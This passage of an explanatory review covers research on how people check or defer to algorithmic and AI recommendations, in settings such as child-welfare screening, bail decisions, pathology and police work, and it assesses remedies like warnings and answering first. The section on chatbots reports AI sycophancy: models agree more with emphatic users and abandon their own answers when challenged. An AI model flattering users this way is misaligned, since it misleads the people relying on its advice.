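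The participants moved towards the model's answer less when it was wrong than when it was right, but the difference was too small to make them more accurate than the model.

Recchia and colleagues also re-examined data from an influential experiment by Bowman and colleagues (2022), in which people who talked with a language model outperformed both the model and people working alone. On factual questions, people were right more often after short conversations than after long ones, and did best with no conversation at all. This suggests that they answered when they knew the answer and otherwise deferred to the model. Someone who is certain of 20 per cent of the answers and defers on the rest to a model that is right 75 per cent of the time will score 80 per cent without judging any of the model's arguments. This strategy no longer beats the model alone once the model can correctly answer every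 question the person can.

### Child-welfare screeners and a faulty score

Researchers often plant errors in laboratory studies but rarely in workplaces, where nobody may deliberately give a child-protection worker a false risk score. A computer fault in Allegheny County's screening tool produced such false scores, and De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) used it in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* to study whether the county's hotline workers corrected the mistakes.

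From August 2016, these workers saw a risk score from 1 to 20, based on public records, when they decided which reports the county should investigate. If the estimated risk that a child would be taken into care was high enough, the tool also flagged the report for investigation, and a worker needed a supervisor's approval to turn the report down. The county later discovered that the tool had received wrong inputs, often zeros for families that had a history. De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated the scores and compared them with those the workers had seen.

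The workers investigated 66 per cent of all flagged reports and 57 per cent of those flagged by mistake. They rejected the other 43 per cent of mistaken flags, even though each rejection needed approval. They were better at catching scores that were too low. Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60 per cent of those whose score should have been higher and about 30 per cent of the others. When the recalculated score was high enough to trigger a flag, they investigated at about the same rate whatever score they had seen, even if it was more than 12 points too low. Scores that were too high affected their decisions less, except at the top of the scale.

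Later events supported the workers' judgement. When a social worker visited the families with scores between 11 and 15, the county opened a case for more than half of those whose score had been too low and for about 15 per cent of the others.

A score counts as "wrong" here if it differs from the recalculated score, which is itself only a prediction, and most of the errors were small. But this is still good evidence that people can correct a system during real work with serious consequences.

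This is weaker evidence that the workers noticed anything wrong. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that the workers might have detected the fault if the tool had displayed its inputs, which implies that they did not. The workers had the phone call and the county's records. If a caller described a family with a long history and the records confirmed it, a worker had reason to investigate whether or not she thought the score was odd. The workers corrected many of the errors by making their own decisions on better information, but the fault remained until somebody checked the data.

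### Judges who override bail recommendations

The evidence from American bail hearings is much less favourable. Judges decide whether to release defendants before trial, and in some courts an algorithm recommends a decision based on the risk that the defendant will miss a hearing or commit another crime. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2025) found that 90 per cent of the judges studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. Most of these judges' overrides were no better than random, like those of the reviewer who corrected 5 errors but changed 45 right answers to wrong ones.

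Such a comparison is difficult because only released defendants can miss a hearing or reoffend. If a judge detains a defendant whom the algorithm would have released, nobody finds out what that defendant would have done. Angelova and colleagues developed statistical methods to estimate how accurate the overrides were despite this gap, so their figures depend partly on the methods' assumptions.

The other 10 per cent of judges outperformed the algorithm in both accuracy and fairness. Angelova and colleagues find that these judges were more likely to use relevant information that the algorithm did not have. An average across all the judges would have hidden this group, and a court that abolished overrides because of that average would lose the good overrides as well as the bad ones.

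Judges also follow or reject recommendations for reasons unrelated to whether the recommendations are right. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges up for re-election were much more likely to follow a recommendation to detain a high-risk defendant just before the vote, and returned to normal shortly afterwards. Misconduct by defendants hardly changed, so public scrutiny had altered how often judges overrode recommendations without making their overrides noticeably better.

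Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, compared bail cases in which judges received an algorithm's recommendation with cases in which they did not. In borderline cases, a lenient recommendation made lenient decisions 30 to 40 per cent more common. She suggests that recommendations change how much blame judges risk for their decisions, since a judge who releases someone on the algorithm's advice can point to that advice if things go wrong.

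Some overrides may introduce the unfairness that a recommendation was meant to avoid. In *It's only fair when I think it's fair*, Zipperling, Deck and colleagues (2025) asked people to judge credit applicants and, in a second experiment, how likely criminals were to reoffend. Participants decided each case, saw an AI recommendation and decided again. They overrode the AI more often when its treatment of men and women differed from their own, which could turn fair recommendations into unfair decisions. Each participant saw only ten credit applicants, so the measure of any one person's bias is rough. But the result fits the earlier studies of experts, who were more favourable to advice that matched their views.

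### People with AI compared with the better of the two

The most comprehensive synthesis is a meta-analysis of 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023 (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024). As Recchia and colleagues summarise it, people working with AI did significantly worse on average than the better of the two alone. Working together tended to reduce accuracy in making decisions and improve performance in creating content. The combination usually outperformed both the person and the AI when the person was the better of the two, but usually did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

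This fits the earlier example, in which the more accurate of the pathologist and the system was right in most disagreements. A reviewer who is more accurate than the system can reduce its errors even if she always trusts her own judgment. If she is less accurate, she has to pick out the minority of disagreements in which she is right.

A person and an AI together can do worse than the better of the two alone and still catch many errors, like the caseworkers who corrected 30 of the software's mistakes but overturned 50 of its right answers. Results also vary widely around the average, which may be out of date, since Vaccaro and colleagues found no overall loss or gain when they looked only at experiments from 2022 and 2023.

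A newer synthesis by Liu and colleagues combined 52 studies of clinicians who worked with AI, according to Qian (2026) in *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment*. AI generally improved the clinicians' performance, but clinicians with AI outperformed both clinicians alone and AI alone less often than the researchers had expected. This result is more encouraging than Vaccaro and colleagues', partly because improving on clinicians alone is an easier test than outperforming both. The easier test is useful to a hospital that has already decided to keep its doctors, but one considering full automation needs to know whether doctors improve on the AI's performance.

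*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial in which 50 physicians diagnosed written cases, half with a language model as well as their usual resources and half with only their usual resources. Access to the model made no significant difference to their scores. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it, though the margin could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 30. The physicians with the model had access to better answers than their own but didn't take full advantage of them. This is the reverse of automation bias, and a reviewer who ignores good advice in this way will also change right answers to wrong ones.

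As systems improve, more reviewers will perform worse than the systems they check. These reviewers can correct a system's errors only if they have information it lacks or can recognize the cases it handles poorly.

### Why some reviewers succeed

The two most successful groups on the job, the Allegheny screeners and the best tenth of judges, used information the software lacked. A screener who hears a frightened neighbour describe a house has evidence that was never in the database, so her errors are likely to differ from the tool's. In the mammography experiment, the tool's grades were supposedly based on the same image the radiologists saw. The radiologists had no other source of information, so they could correct a wrong grade only by reading the image better.

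People do not always use the information available to them. Recchia and colleagues' participants had internet access and 20 minutes per question, but many could not recognise what would count as evidence against the model's answer. The screeners knew what to look for because they had made these decisions for years without a score. De-Arteaga and colleagues wonder whether workers who start when the tool is already in use will do as well.

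Experience helped in both radiology experiments, but it cannot be the whole explanation, because judges have plenty of experience too. Judges never learn which of the people they detained would have behaved well, so years on the bench may teach them little about unnecessary detentions. An endoscopist who removes a growth can learn from the laboratory what it was, whatever her diagnosis. This difference in feedback may explain the results, but that remains a conjecture because none of these studies gave feedback to some reviewers and withheld it from others.

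Reviewers may catch most errors in one direction and few in the other, and an overall correction rate would not show this. Allegheny's screeners corrected scores that were too low more reliably than scores that were too high. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite a study in which Maryland judges who received mistaken sentencing recommendations tended to follow those that were too lenient, at least for violent offences, and to discount those that were too harsh.

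### A decisive field test

The advice in the laboratory studies was often wrong: for 17 per cent of the images in Vicente and Matute's study, 25 per cent of the questions in Recchia and colleagues' study, 30 per cent of the later mammograms, and half of the patients for physicians in the flawed group. Researchers need errors to study, but people who use a system that fails once in 100 cases have less reason to stay alert than these participants did. A field test would have to follow enough cases to include the system's real errors.

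Colonoscopy would be a good setting because a laboratory can establish the correct diagnosis whatever the doctor decides. Several hospitals could send every growth for examination, including those on which the doctor and the software agreed. As in the experiment proposed for pathologists, doctors would record a diagnosis and then look again, in a random half of cases without seeing the software's diagnosis. The software would still record its diagnosis in those cases for comparison.

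The researchers would count how many of the software's errors the doctor corrected, separating those that matched her first judgement from those that did not. They would also count the right answers she changed to wrong ones. If the software is wrong about one growth in ten and 30 per cent of its errors match the doctor's first judgement, 1,000 growths with the software's diagnosis shown would include only 30 matching errors. To collect 300, the hospitals would need 10,000 growths with the diagnosis shown and another 10,000 with it hidden. This may be why laboratory researchers prefer to plant errors.

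Doctors should also be able to mark a recommendation as doubtful without changing it. That would help distinguish doctors who miss an error from those who notice it but defer anyway, as many of Vicente and Matute's participants may have done. Doctors who miss errors might need better information or more time, while those who defer might need a hospital that doesn't penalise them for disagreeing.

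The test should last at least a year. If doctors gradually start to judge cases as the software does, their first judgements will match its errors more often in month twelve than in month one. Asking for a first judgement may itself make doctors more careful, so in some randomly chosen cases the software should show its diagnosis straight away, as it would in ordinary use.

Courts could not copy this design, because nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done if released. A child-protection agency could come closer by investigating a small random sample of the reports that both the worker and the tool would have dismissed. If both are wrong about such a report, a child may be left at risk, and the county's existing records contain no investigation that would reveal the error.

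## Do explanations, warnings and answering first restore independent checking?

Software designers have proposed several ways to get reviewers to check recommendations for themselves. Most change what reviewers see on screen or when they see it, so an agency could adopt them without changing how it chooses and tests its systems. Experiments have had mixed results, partly because a change that stops people deferring to the software can also make them cling to their own view.

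### What a remedy has to change

Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Deciding Fast and Slow*, model how a biased person answers a yes-or-no question with an AI system's help. In plain words, their formula is:

final odds = (prior odds)^γ × (strength of the evidence)^α × (strength of the AI's advice)^β

The strength of the evidence or the advice is how many times more likely it would be if the answer were yes than if it were no. For someone who reasons soundly, all three exponents are 1. In confirmation bias, γ is above 1, so she gives her prior belief too much weight. If she anchors on the AI's answer, which is one way automation bias can arise, β is above 1.

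Suppose a pathologist has to decide whether a sample contains enough tumour cells for a genetic test. The referral note describes a large, solid tumour, so before looking at the slide she puts the odds that there are enough at 3 to 1. The slide's appearance is four times as likely if there are too few cells (a strength of 1/4). The software, which is right four times for every time it is wrong, reports that there are enough (a strength of 4). Her odds should be 3 × 1/4 × 4 = 3, or 75 per cent. If γ is 2, they rise to 9, or 90 per cent. If β is 2, they rise to 12, or 92 per cent.

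Either bias makes her too confident, and her final answer looks much the same, but the remedies differ. Making her more sceptical of the software lowers β but does not change γ.

### Explanations

An explanation should help a reviewer catch mistakes by showing her what the system relied on. If software labelled a husky a wolf and highlighted the snow behind it as the reason, a reviewer could see that the software had relied on the background instead of the animal. Selten and colleagues cite research in which explanations enabled people to spot an algorithm's mistakes, but also a study in which explanations persuaded people to follow incorrect recommendations.

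One experiment found that Dutch police officers trusted advice more when it matched their own judgement. Explaining the advice raised their trust by only about 0.13 points on a seven-point scale, and the true effect could plausibly be anything from a fall of 0.13 to a rise of 0.40. The officers did notice the explanations, because they rated the explained recommendations as more detailed.

Average trust is a poor measure of whether explanations work, because a perfect explanation would raise trust in right recommendations and lower it in wrong ones, and the two effects could cancel out. The explanations were also unlikely to reveal a mistake that the AI and the officers shared, because the researchers had written them with the help of police officers. In the cash machine robbery, for example, the AI's stated reason was the officers' own belief that robbers often flee by motorway.

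Mehrotra, Gadiraju and colleagues (2025), in *Even explanations will not help in trusting [this] fundamentally biased system*, set a task with right and wrong answers. Twelve retired Dutch police officers and 180 laypeople each decided where to send a patrol in eight rounds. In each round, they read investigation notes, chose a location, saw a mock AI system's choice, and then made a final choice. Some saw no explanation of the AI's choice, while others saw a written one, a diagram or both. The explanations gave the weight of each factor, the system's confidence and the reasons for its uncertainty.

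No format made people better at knowing when to trust the system. Officers who saw both text and a diagram reported more trust (61 on a scale from −100 to 100, compared with 41 for the others) but did not make better decisions. The trust figures mean little because there were only twelve officers, about three per format. The result for laypeople is more reliable because there were 45 in each group.

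However, the design gave explanations little chance to improve decisions. The researchers fixed in advance which rounds the AI would get right. It was right in two of the four rounds they had classed as trustworthy and two of the four they had not. Even a participant who always recognised when the AI was trustworthy would have gained nothing by following it only then. This does not explain why explanations also did not help participants recognise when the AI was trustworthy, which the researchers measured separately.

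Half of the officers wrote that they had followed their own reasoning before looking at the recommendation. Mehrotra and colleagues conclude that the officers used the AI to confirm their professional judgement. An explanation can make this easier by giving someone who has already decided a ready-made justification. Explanations also take effort to read, and twelve of the laypeople reported that they accepted the AI's answer when an explanation was hard to follow.

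Rastogi and colleagues summarise *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal and colleagues, 2021) as finding that explanations supporting the AI's decision tended to worsen over-reliance. One would expect this if explanations make both right and wrong recommendations more convincing. Vicente and Matute (2026) report in *Warning people about the risk of AI error* that the meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant effect of explanations on how well people and AI perform together. Whether an explanation helps or harms probably depends on whether it contains something the reviewer can check against the case.

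### Answering before the advice appears

A recommendation cannot shape an answer that a reviewer committed to before seeing it. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) tested whether answering first leads to better decisions. In the first of two experiments, 150 people in Spain read witness statements about three defendants and judged whether the probability of guilt was high, medium or low. A mock AI system also gave a verdict, which people could confirm or change. In the third case its verdict contradicted the statements.

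Half of the participants judged each defendant first and then saw the AI's verdict. The other half saw the AI's verdict first, confirmed or changed it, and then gave a judgement of their own. These are the shares who were right in the case that the AI got wrong:

| | Judged first | Saw the AI's verdict first |
|---|---|---|
| Own judgement, without the AI's verdict on the screen | 66% | 37% |
| Decision to confirm or change the AI's verdict | 43% | 34% |

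People who judged before seeing the wrong verdict made much better judgements, but they lost most of that advantage once they saw it. The remaining 9-point gap could easily be due to chance (p = 0.256).

Of the 74 people who judged first, only ten ended with the AI's wrong answer. Another 32 ended with the right one, so the remaining 32 must have chosen "medium". The AI's verdict mostly made people unsure. In a real case, that doubt might lead them to look again, but here they had no more evidence to look at.

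The second experiment used clearer statements, nine cases and 260 people. When the statements pointed to innocence and the AI suggested guilt, people who judged first rated the probability of guilt at 18 out of 100 on average, compared with 28 for those who had already seen the AI's verdict. But when they confirmed or changed the AI's verdicts, only 31 per cent of those who had judged first were right in all three cases that the AI got wrong, compared with 30 per cent of the other group. The switch from a 100-point scale to three options may have lowered both figures, because someone who had rated guilt at 35 out of 100 could choose "medium" without changing her mind. The first experiment used the same three options throughout, so it does not have this problem.

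Answering first can improve the final decision, but it does not do so reliably. Agudo and colleagues describe an experiment by Green and Chen that did find a benefit. People predicted whether defendants would miss a court hearing or be arrested before trial. Those who made a prediction, saw the algorithm's and then predicted again were more accurate than those who saw the algorithm's prediction first or never saw it.

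The main drawback of answering first is the time it takes, since the reviewer decides every case twice. It would be quicker to let her read the evidence before the software's output without recording an answer. In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) showed 278 people customer reviews of four products and an AI summary of reviews. The summary influenced opinions more when people saw it before the reviews, while the reviews had a similar influence in either order. Rating a camera is very different from judging a defendant, but a benefits office could easily show reviewers the payslips before the summary.

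### Does a first answer become something to defend?

A reviewer who answers before seeing the software's output avoids its influence, but she then has her own answer to confirm. If the software agrees, she has little reason to consider other answers. If it disagrees, she may defend her answer because she has already recorded it.

In the earlier example with independent errors, the pathologist and the AI agreed on the right answer in 56 of 100 cases and disagreed in 38. If she always followed the AI, she was right 80 times. If recording her own answer first makes her keep it in half of the disagreements, regardless of who is right, she is right 75 times. But if each disagreement makes her look at the slide again and she settles 30 of the 38 correctly, she is right 86 times. Whether answering first helps therefore depends mostly on what she does when the AI disagrees with her.

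Participants in the first experiment on defendants do not seem to have been very attached to their answers, because many abandoned a correct one. But Agudo and colleagues do not report how often people corrected a wrong first answer after the AI gave the right verdict, which is when stubbornness would do harm. They cite an experiment by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues in which people predicted whether defendants would reoffend and seldom changed their predictions after seeing a computer program's. These people may have been stubborn, or they may have been sensible, because the researchers had told them that the program was right only 68 per cent of the time.

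Recording the pathologist's answer first does not help in the six cases where she and the AI are both wrong. Agudo and colleagues suggest that a person should judge first, the AI should offer a second opinion, and an auditor or committee should examine any discrepancy. Shared mistakes produce no discrepancy, so they would go unexamined unless the auditor or committee also checked a sample of the cases where the person and the AI agreed.

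Asking people to record their observations first, rather than a verdict, might reduce the problem, although none of these experiments tested this. The pathologist could record her cell counts from three areas of the slide before seeing the software's figure, and reach her conclusion afterwards. She would then have independent evidence on file without a position to defend.

### Making people stop and think

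Answering first is a form of cognitive forcing, which adds a step to make people think before they accept an answer. In *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca and colleagues, 2021), people had to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in a dish and choose a replacement. According to Agudo and colleagues' summary, when the AI was wrong, people who answered before seeing its advice did better and followed it less often than people who saw the advice first. Every group that received wrong advice still showed some automation bias.

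This is a better result than Agudo and colleagues obtained in their experiments. The tasks differ in many ways, so it is hard to know why. Perhaps someone who knows that rice contains more carbohydrate than chicken has a definite reason to reject the AI's answer, whereas the probability of a stranger's guilt is always open to some doubt.

Giving people extra time is another way to slow them down. People who start from a number on the screen tend to adjust it too little, because adjusting takes effort and they stop at the first plausible answer. Rastogi and colleagues found that people with more time for a decision were less anchored to the AI's prediction. Because time is limited, the researchers also tested giving more of it to cases in which the AI was less confident. This helped people reject wrong predictions that the AI had made with low confidence, but overall performance was roughly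 the same as under the other ways of allocating time that they tested.

This method cannot help much with confident mistakes, because reviewers would have the least time for them. More time may not help with confirmation bias either, because a reviewer who is looking only for support will find more of it. The freelancers who spent about 20 minutes researching each of GPT-4's answers became more confident even in the wrong ones.

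Cognitive forcing also depends on people's patience. A pathologist who must enter an estimate before seeing the software's may find this tedious by her fortieth slide and start typing rough numbers to get past the screen. The hospital's record of first judgements would then include estimates she had barely considered. If managers let staff skip the step on busy days, it would be missing when staff were most likely to defer to the software.

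### Warnings that the AI makes mistakes

A warning is the easiest remedy to apply, and it is close to the AI Act's requirement that overseers be able to remain aware of automation bias. Vicente and Matute tested warnings in three experiments with the cell images from their earlier study. The mock AI again mislabelled one kind of image every time, and participants later classified more images without it.

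The table gives the share of that kind of image that people misclassified.

| Experiment and group | With the AI's labels | Afterwards, without them |
|---|---|---|
| 1: told that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong | 13% | 7% |
| 1: told that 80% were correct | 20% | 13% |
| 1: told neither | 29% | 19% |
| 2: general warning | 17% | 14% |
| 2: no warning | 30% | 28% |
| 3: general warning | 32% | 15% |
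| 3: no warning | 35% | 24% |
| 3: general warning, but never saw the AI's labels | 4% | 6% |

In the first experiment, 175 students read that the AI was wrong 20 per cent of the time, that it was right 80 per cent of the time, or neither. The only clear difference in errors was between students who read the error rate and those who read neither figure, and it appeared only in the second half of the images with AI labels. Vicente and Matute advise emphasising the error rate because students who read it made fewer errors than those who read the equivalent success rate, but this difference was not statistically significant.

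In the second experiment, a general warning that AI systems "are not infallible" and can be biased reduced errors by nearly half among 198 people. When the third experiment repeated the test with 243 people, the warning made almost no difference while the AI was on. People who had read it still made eight times as many errors as those who worked without the AI.

Vicente and Matute argue that the warning in the third experiment still protected people's later judgement. Once the labels were gone, warned participants did not make significantly more errors than those who had never seen the labels, while unwarned participants did. This evidence is weaker than it appears, because the warned and unwarned groups did not differ significantly from each other. A warning may well have some lasting benefit, since the difference went in the same direction in all three experiments. But the third experiment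 gives little reason to rely on a warning while the software is running.

As in the earlier study, noticing that the AI made errors did not stop people from following it. In the third experiment, 81 per cent of people without a warning said they had noticed errors, compared with 85 per cent of those with one. In the first experiment, people who were told nothing estimated the AI's error rate more accurately than the other two groups, yet followed its wrong labels most often.

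A warning about a specific weakness of the AI, such as mistaking immune cells for tumour, might help more than a general warning, but the evidence is limited. Vicente and Matute cite an experiment by Vered and colleagues in which people learned about an AI's limitations and possible sources of error but still followed its incorrect recommendations.

Warnings seem to have few side effects in this task. In the first experiment, people who read about the AI's errors were no worse at classifying the images it labelled correctly. But Vicente and Matute also cite Gaba and colleagues, who found that people were less likely to trust a fair model when it came with an explicit warning about bias. An agency that put the same warning on every system would discourage staff from using its best ones.

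### Evidence in place of a recommendation

Tim Miller, a computer scientist, has proposed a more radical change that he calls evaluative AI. The software helps the reviewer explore the evidence for and against each option without recommending one. A benefits officer, for example, would see which payslips suggest that a claimant earns too much and which suggest that she does not, then decide for himself.

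Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, tested this idea with 290 people in the UK. In each of 20 puzzles, participants saw 16 words and judged whether a given theme linked some of them. One group worked alone. Three groups saw recommendations from GPT-4, which were right 70 per cent of the time. Of these, one saw only the recommendations, one also saw an explanation, and one also had tools to explore alternatives. A fifth group had tools to explore the evidence but saw no recommendation.

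The groups were about equally accurate, so Benk and Miller looked at what kinds of mistakes people made. They used signal detection theory, which separates how well someone can tell yes from no (sensitivity, or d′) from how much evidence she needs before she answers yes (the threshold, or c):

d′ = Z(H) − Z(F)

c = −0.5 × [Z(H) + Z(F)]

H is the share of true cases she answers yes to, and F is the share of false cases she answers yes to. Z converts each share into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, so a share of 50 per cent becomes 0.

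In a hypothetical test, two forensic analysts each examine 100 real matches and 100 false ones. The first accepts 80 of the real matches and 20 of the false ones, for a sensitivity of about 1.7 and a threshold of 0. The second accepts 90 real matches and 34 false ones, for the same sensitivity of about 1.7 but a threshold of about −0.4. The first is right in 160 of the 200 cases and the second in 156, so their accuracy is nearly equal, but the second has accused 14 more innocent people.

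In Benk and Miller's experiment, a recommendation by itself lowered people's thresholds by 0.19 compared with working alone. The drop was 0.21 when the recommendation came with tools to explore alternatives, and 0.34 when it came with an explanation. Evidence without a recommendation lowered thresholds by only 0.09, which could be due to chance. People who knew more about the task were better at telling real themes from false ones, but their knowledge did not affect their thresholds.

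Benk and Miller call the shift a "hidden bias", but whether it does harm depends on where people started. The estimated baseline was 1.16, which is very cautious, so people would still demand a lot of evidence after a drop of 0.34. If missing a real theme is as bad as seeing a false one, a slightly lower threshold could be an improvement. A lower threshold would be worrying in a criminal investigation, where a false match can put an innocent person in prison.

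The advantage of showing evidence alone over showing a recommendation alone is also uncertain, and this comparison matters most to a designer. The two thresholds differed by 0.10, but each estimate has a standard error of 0.06.

The effect on time is clearer, as people took 48.5 seconds per puzzle with evidence alone and 28.9 seconds with a simple recommendation. They spent about two thirds more time with no detectable gain in accuracy, a difference that would be noticeable in an office that handles 1,000 claims a day.

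The format removes the verdict that reviewers might defer to, but it does not force them to consider both sides. If the officer already suspects a claimant, he can open the evidence for fraud and ignore the rest. Benk and Miller did not record what people thought before they used the tools, so their experiment cannot show whether the format reduces confirmation bias. A version worth testing would show the officer the evidence against his first answer before the evidence for it.

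### Turning a statement into a question

Chatbots need a different remedy because their replies can depend on what the user already thinks. In *AI is so sycophantic there's a Reddit channel called 'AITA'*, O'Brien (2026) describes a working paper by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. The institute found that a chatbot's response is less likely to be sycophantic if the chatbot converts the user's statement into a question. Daniel Khashabi, a computer scientist at Johns Hopkins University, told O'Brien that models are more sycophantic when users are more emphatic. Turning a statement into a question would remove some of that emphasis.

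A benefits officer might type, "This claimant is obviously hiding income." The chatbot could rewrite this as "Is this claimant hiding income?" before it answers. This removes the officer's conclusion but still mentions only one possibility. "Are this claimant's usual earnings above or below the limit?" would be more neutral.

The conversion would have to remove the officer's opinions but keep any facts the officer adds, such as that the claimant's employer pays late. It would also have to cover the whole conversation. In the pricing experiment, Claude usually abandoned its own price when challenged, so a neutral first question would not protect an officer who spent the next five messages arguing.

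This remedy changes the advice but not how the officer responds to it. If the chatbot is not told the officer's view, its agreement is better evidence that he is right, but he may still defer to a wrong answer or dismiss one he dislikes. Myra Cheng's team found that chatbots endorse users' actions more often than people do, and O'Brien also reports her suggestion that developers could instruct chatbots to challenge users more, for example by opening with "Wait a minute". This might make an officer think again, but if a chatbot objected to everything, its objections would be as uninformative as constant agreement.

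### Which bias each remedy addresses

| Remedy | Automation bias | Confirmation bias |
|---|---|---|
| Explanations | No reliable benefit, and sometimes more over-reliance | No reliable benefit, and they can justify a decision already made |
| Answering first | Protects the first judgement, but the final decision only sometimes | May make it worse |
| More time | Reduces anchoring on the AI's answer | Little reason to expect a benefit |
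| Warnings | A small and inconsistent benefit | May make it worse when the advice conflicts |
| Evidence without a recommendation | Removes the verdict, but the benefit is unproven | Could help if the reviewer examines both sides |
| Turning a statement into a question | No direct effect | Makes a chatbot less likely to repeat the user's view |

The right-hand column is based mostly on reasoning because the experiments mainly tested automation bias. Vicente and Matute used images that people classified almost perfectly on their own, and the witness statements in Agudo and colleagues' second experiment pointed clearly to one verdict. Such tasks are good for measuring whether wrong advice leads people away from a right answer, but they provide little evidence about people who start with a wrong answer and need the software to correct them.

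Answering first and warnings are the remedies most likely to replace one bias with the other, since both encourage people to rely on their own judgement. The example of the pathologist with the referral note shows how this could happen. Her prior odds are again 3 to 1 that the sample has enough tumour, and the slide again suggests that it does not, with a strength of 1/4. This time the software also answers that there is not enough, so its answer has a strength of 1/4 too. If she weighed everything correctly, she would be 16 per cent sure that the sample had enough tumour.

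Suppose confirmation bias leads a pathologist to give her prior belief double weight (γ = 2). After seeing the software's output, she is 36 per cent sure that the sample can support the test. She still rejects the sample, because the output partly offsets her bias. Then the hospital adds a warning about AI errors, and she gives the output only half the weight it deserves (β = 0.5). She is now 53 per cent sure and sends the sample for a test that it probably cannot support. The same warning would help a colleague who had been giving the software too much weight, so a hospital would need to know which bias its pathologists have before choosing a remedy.
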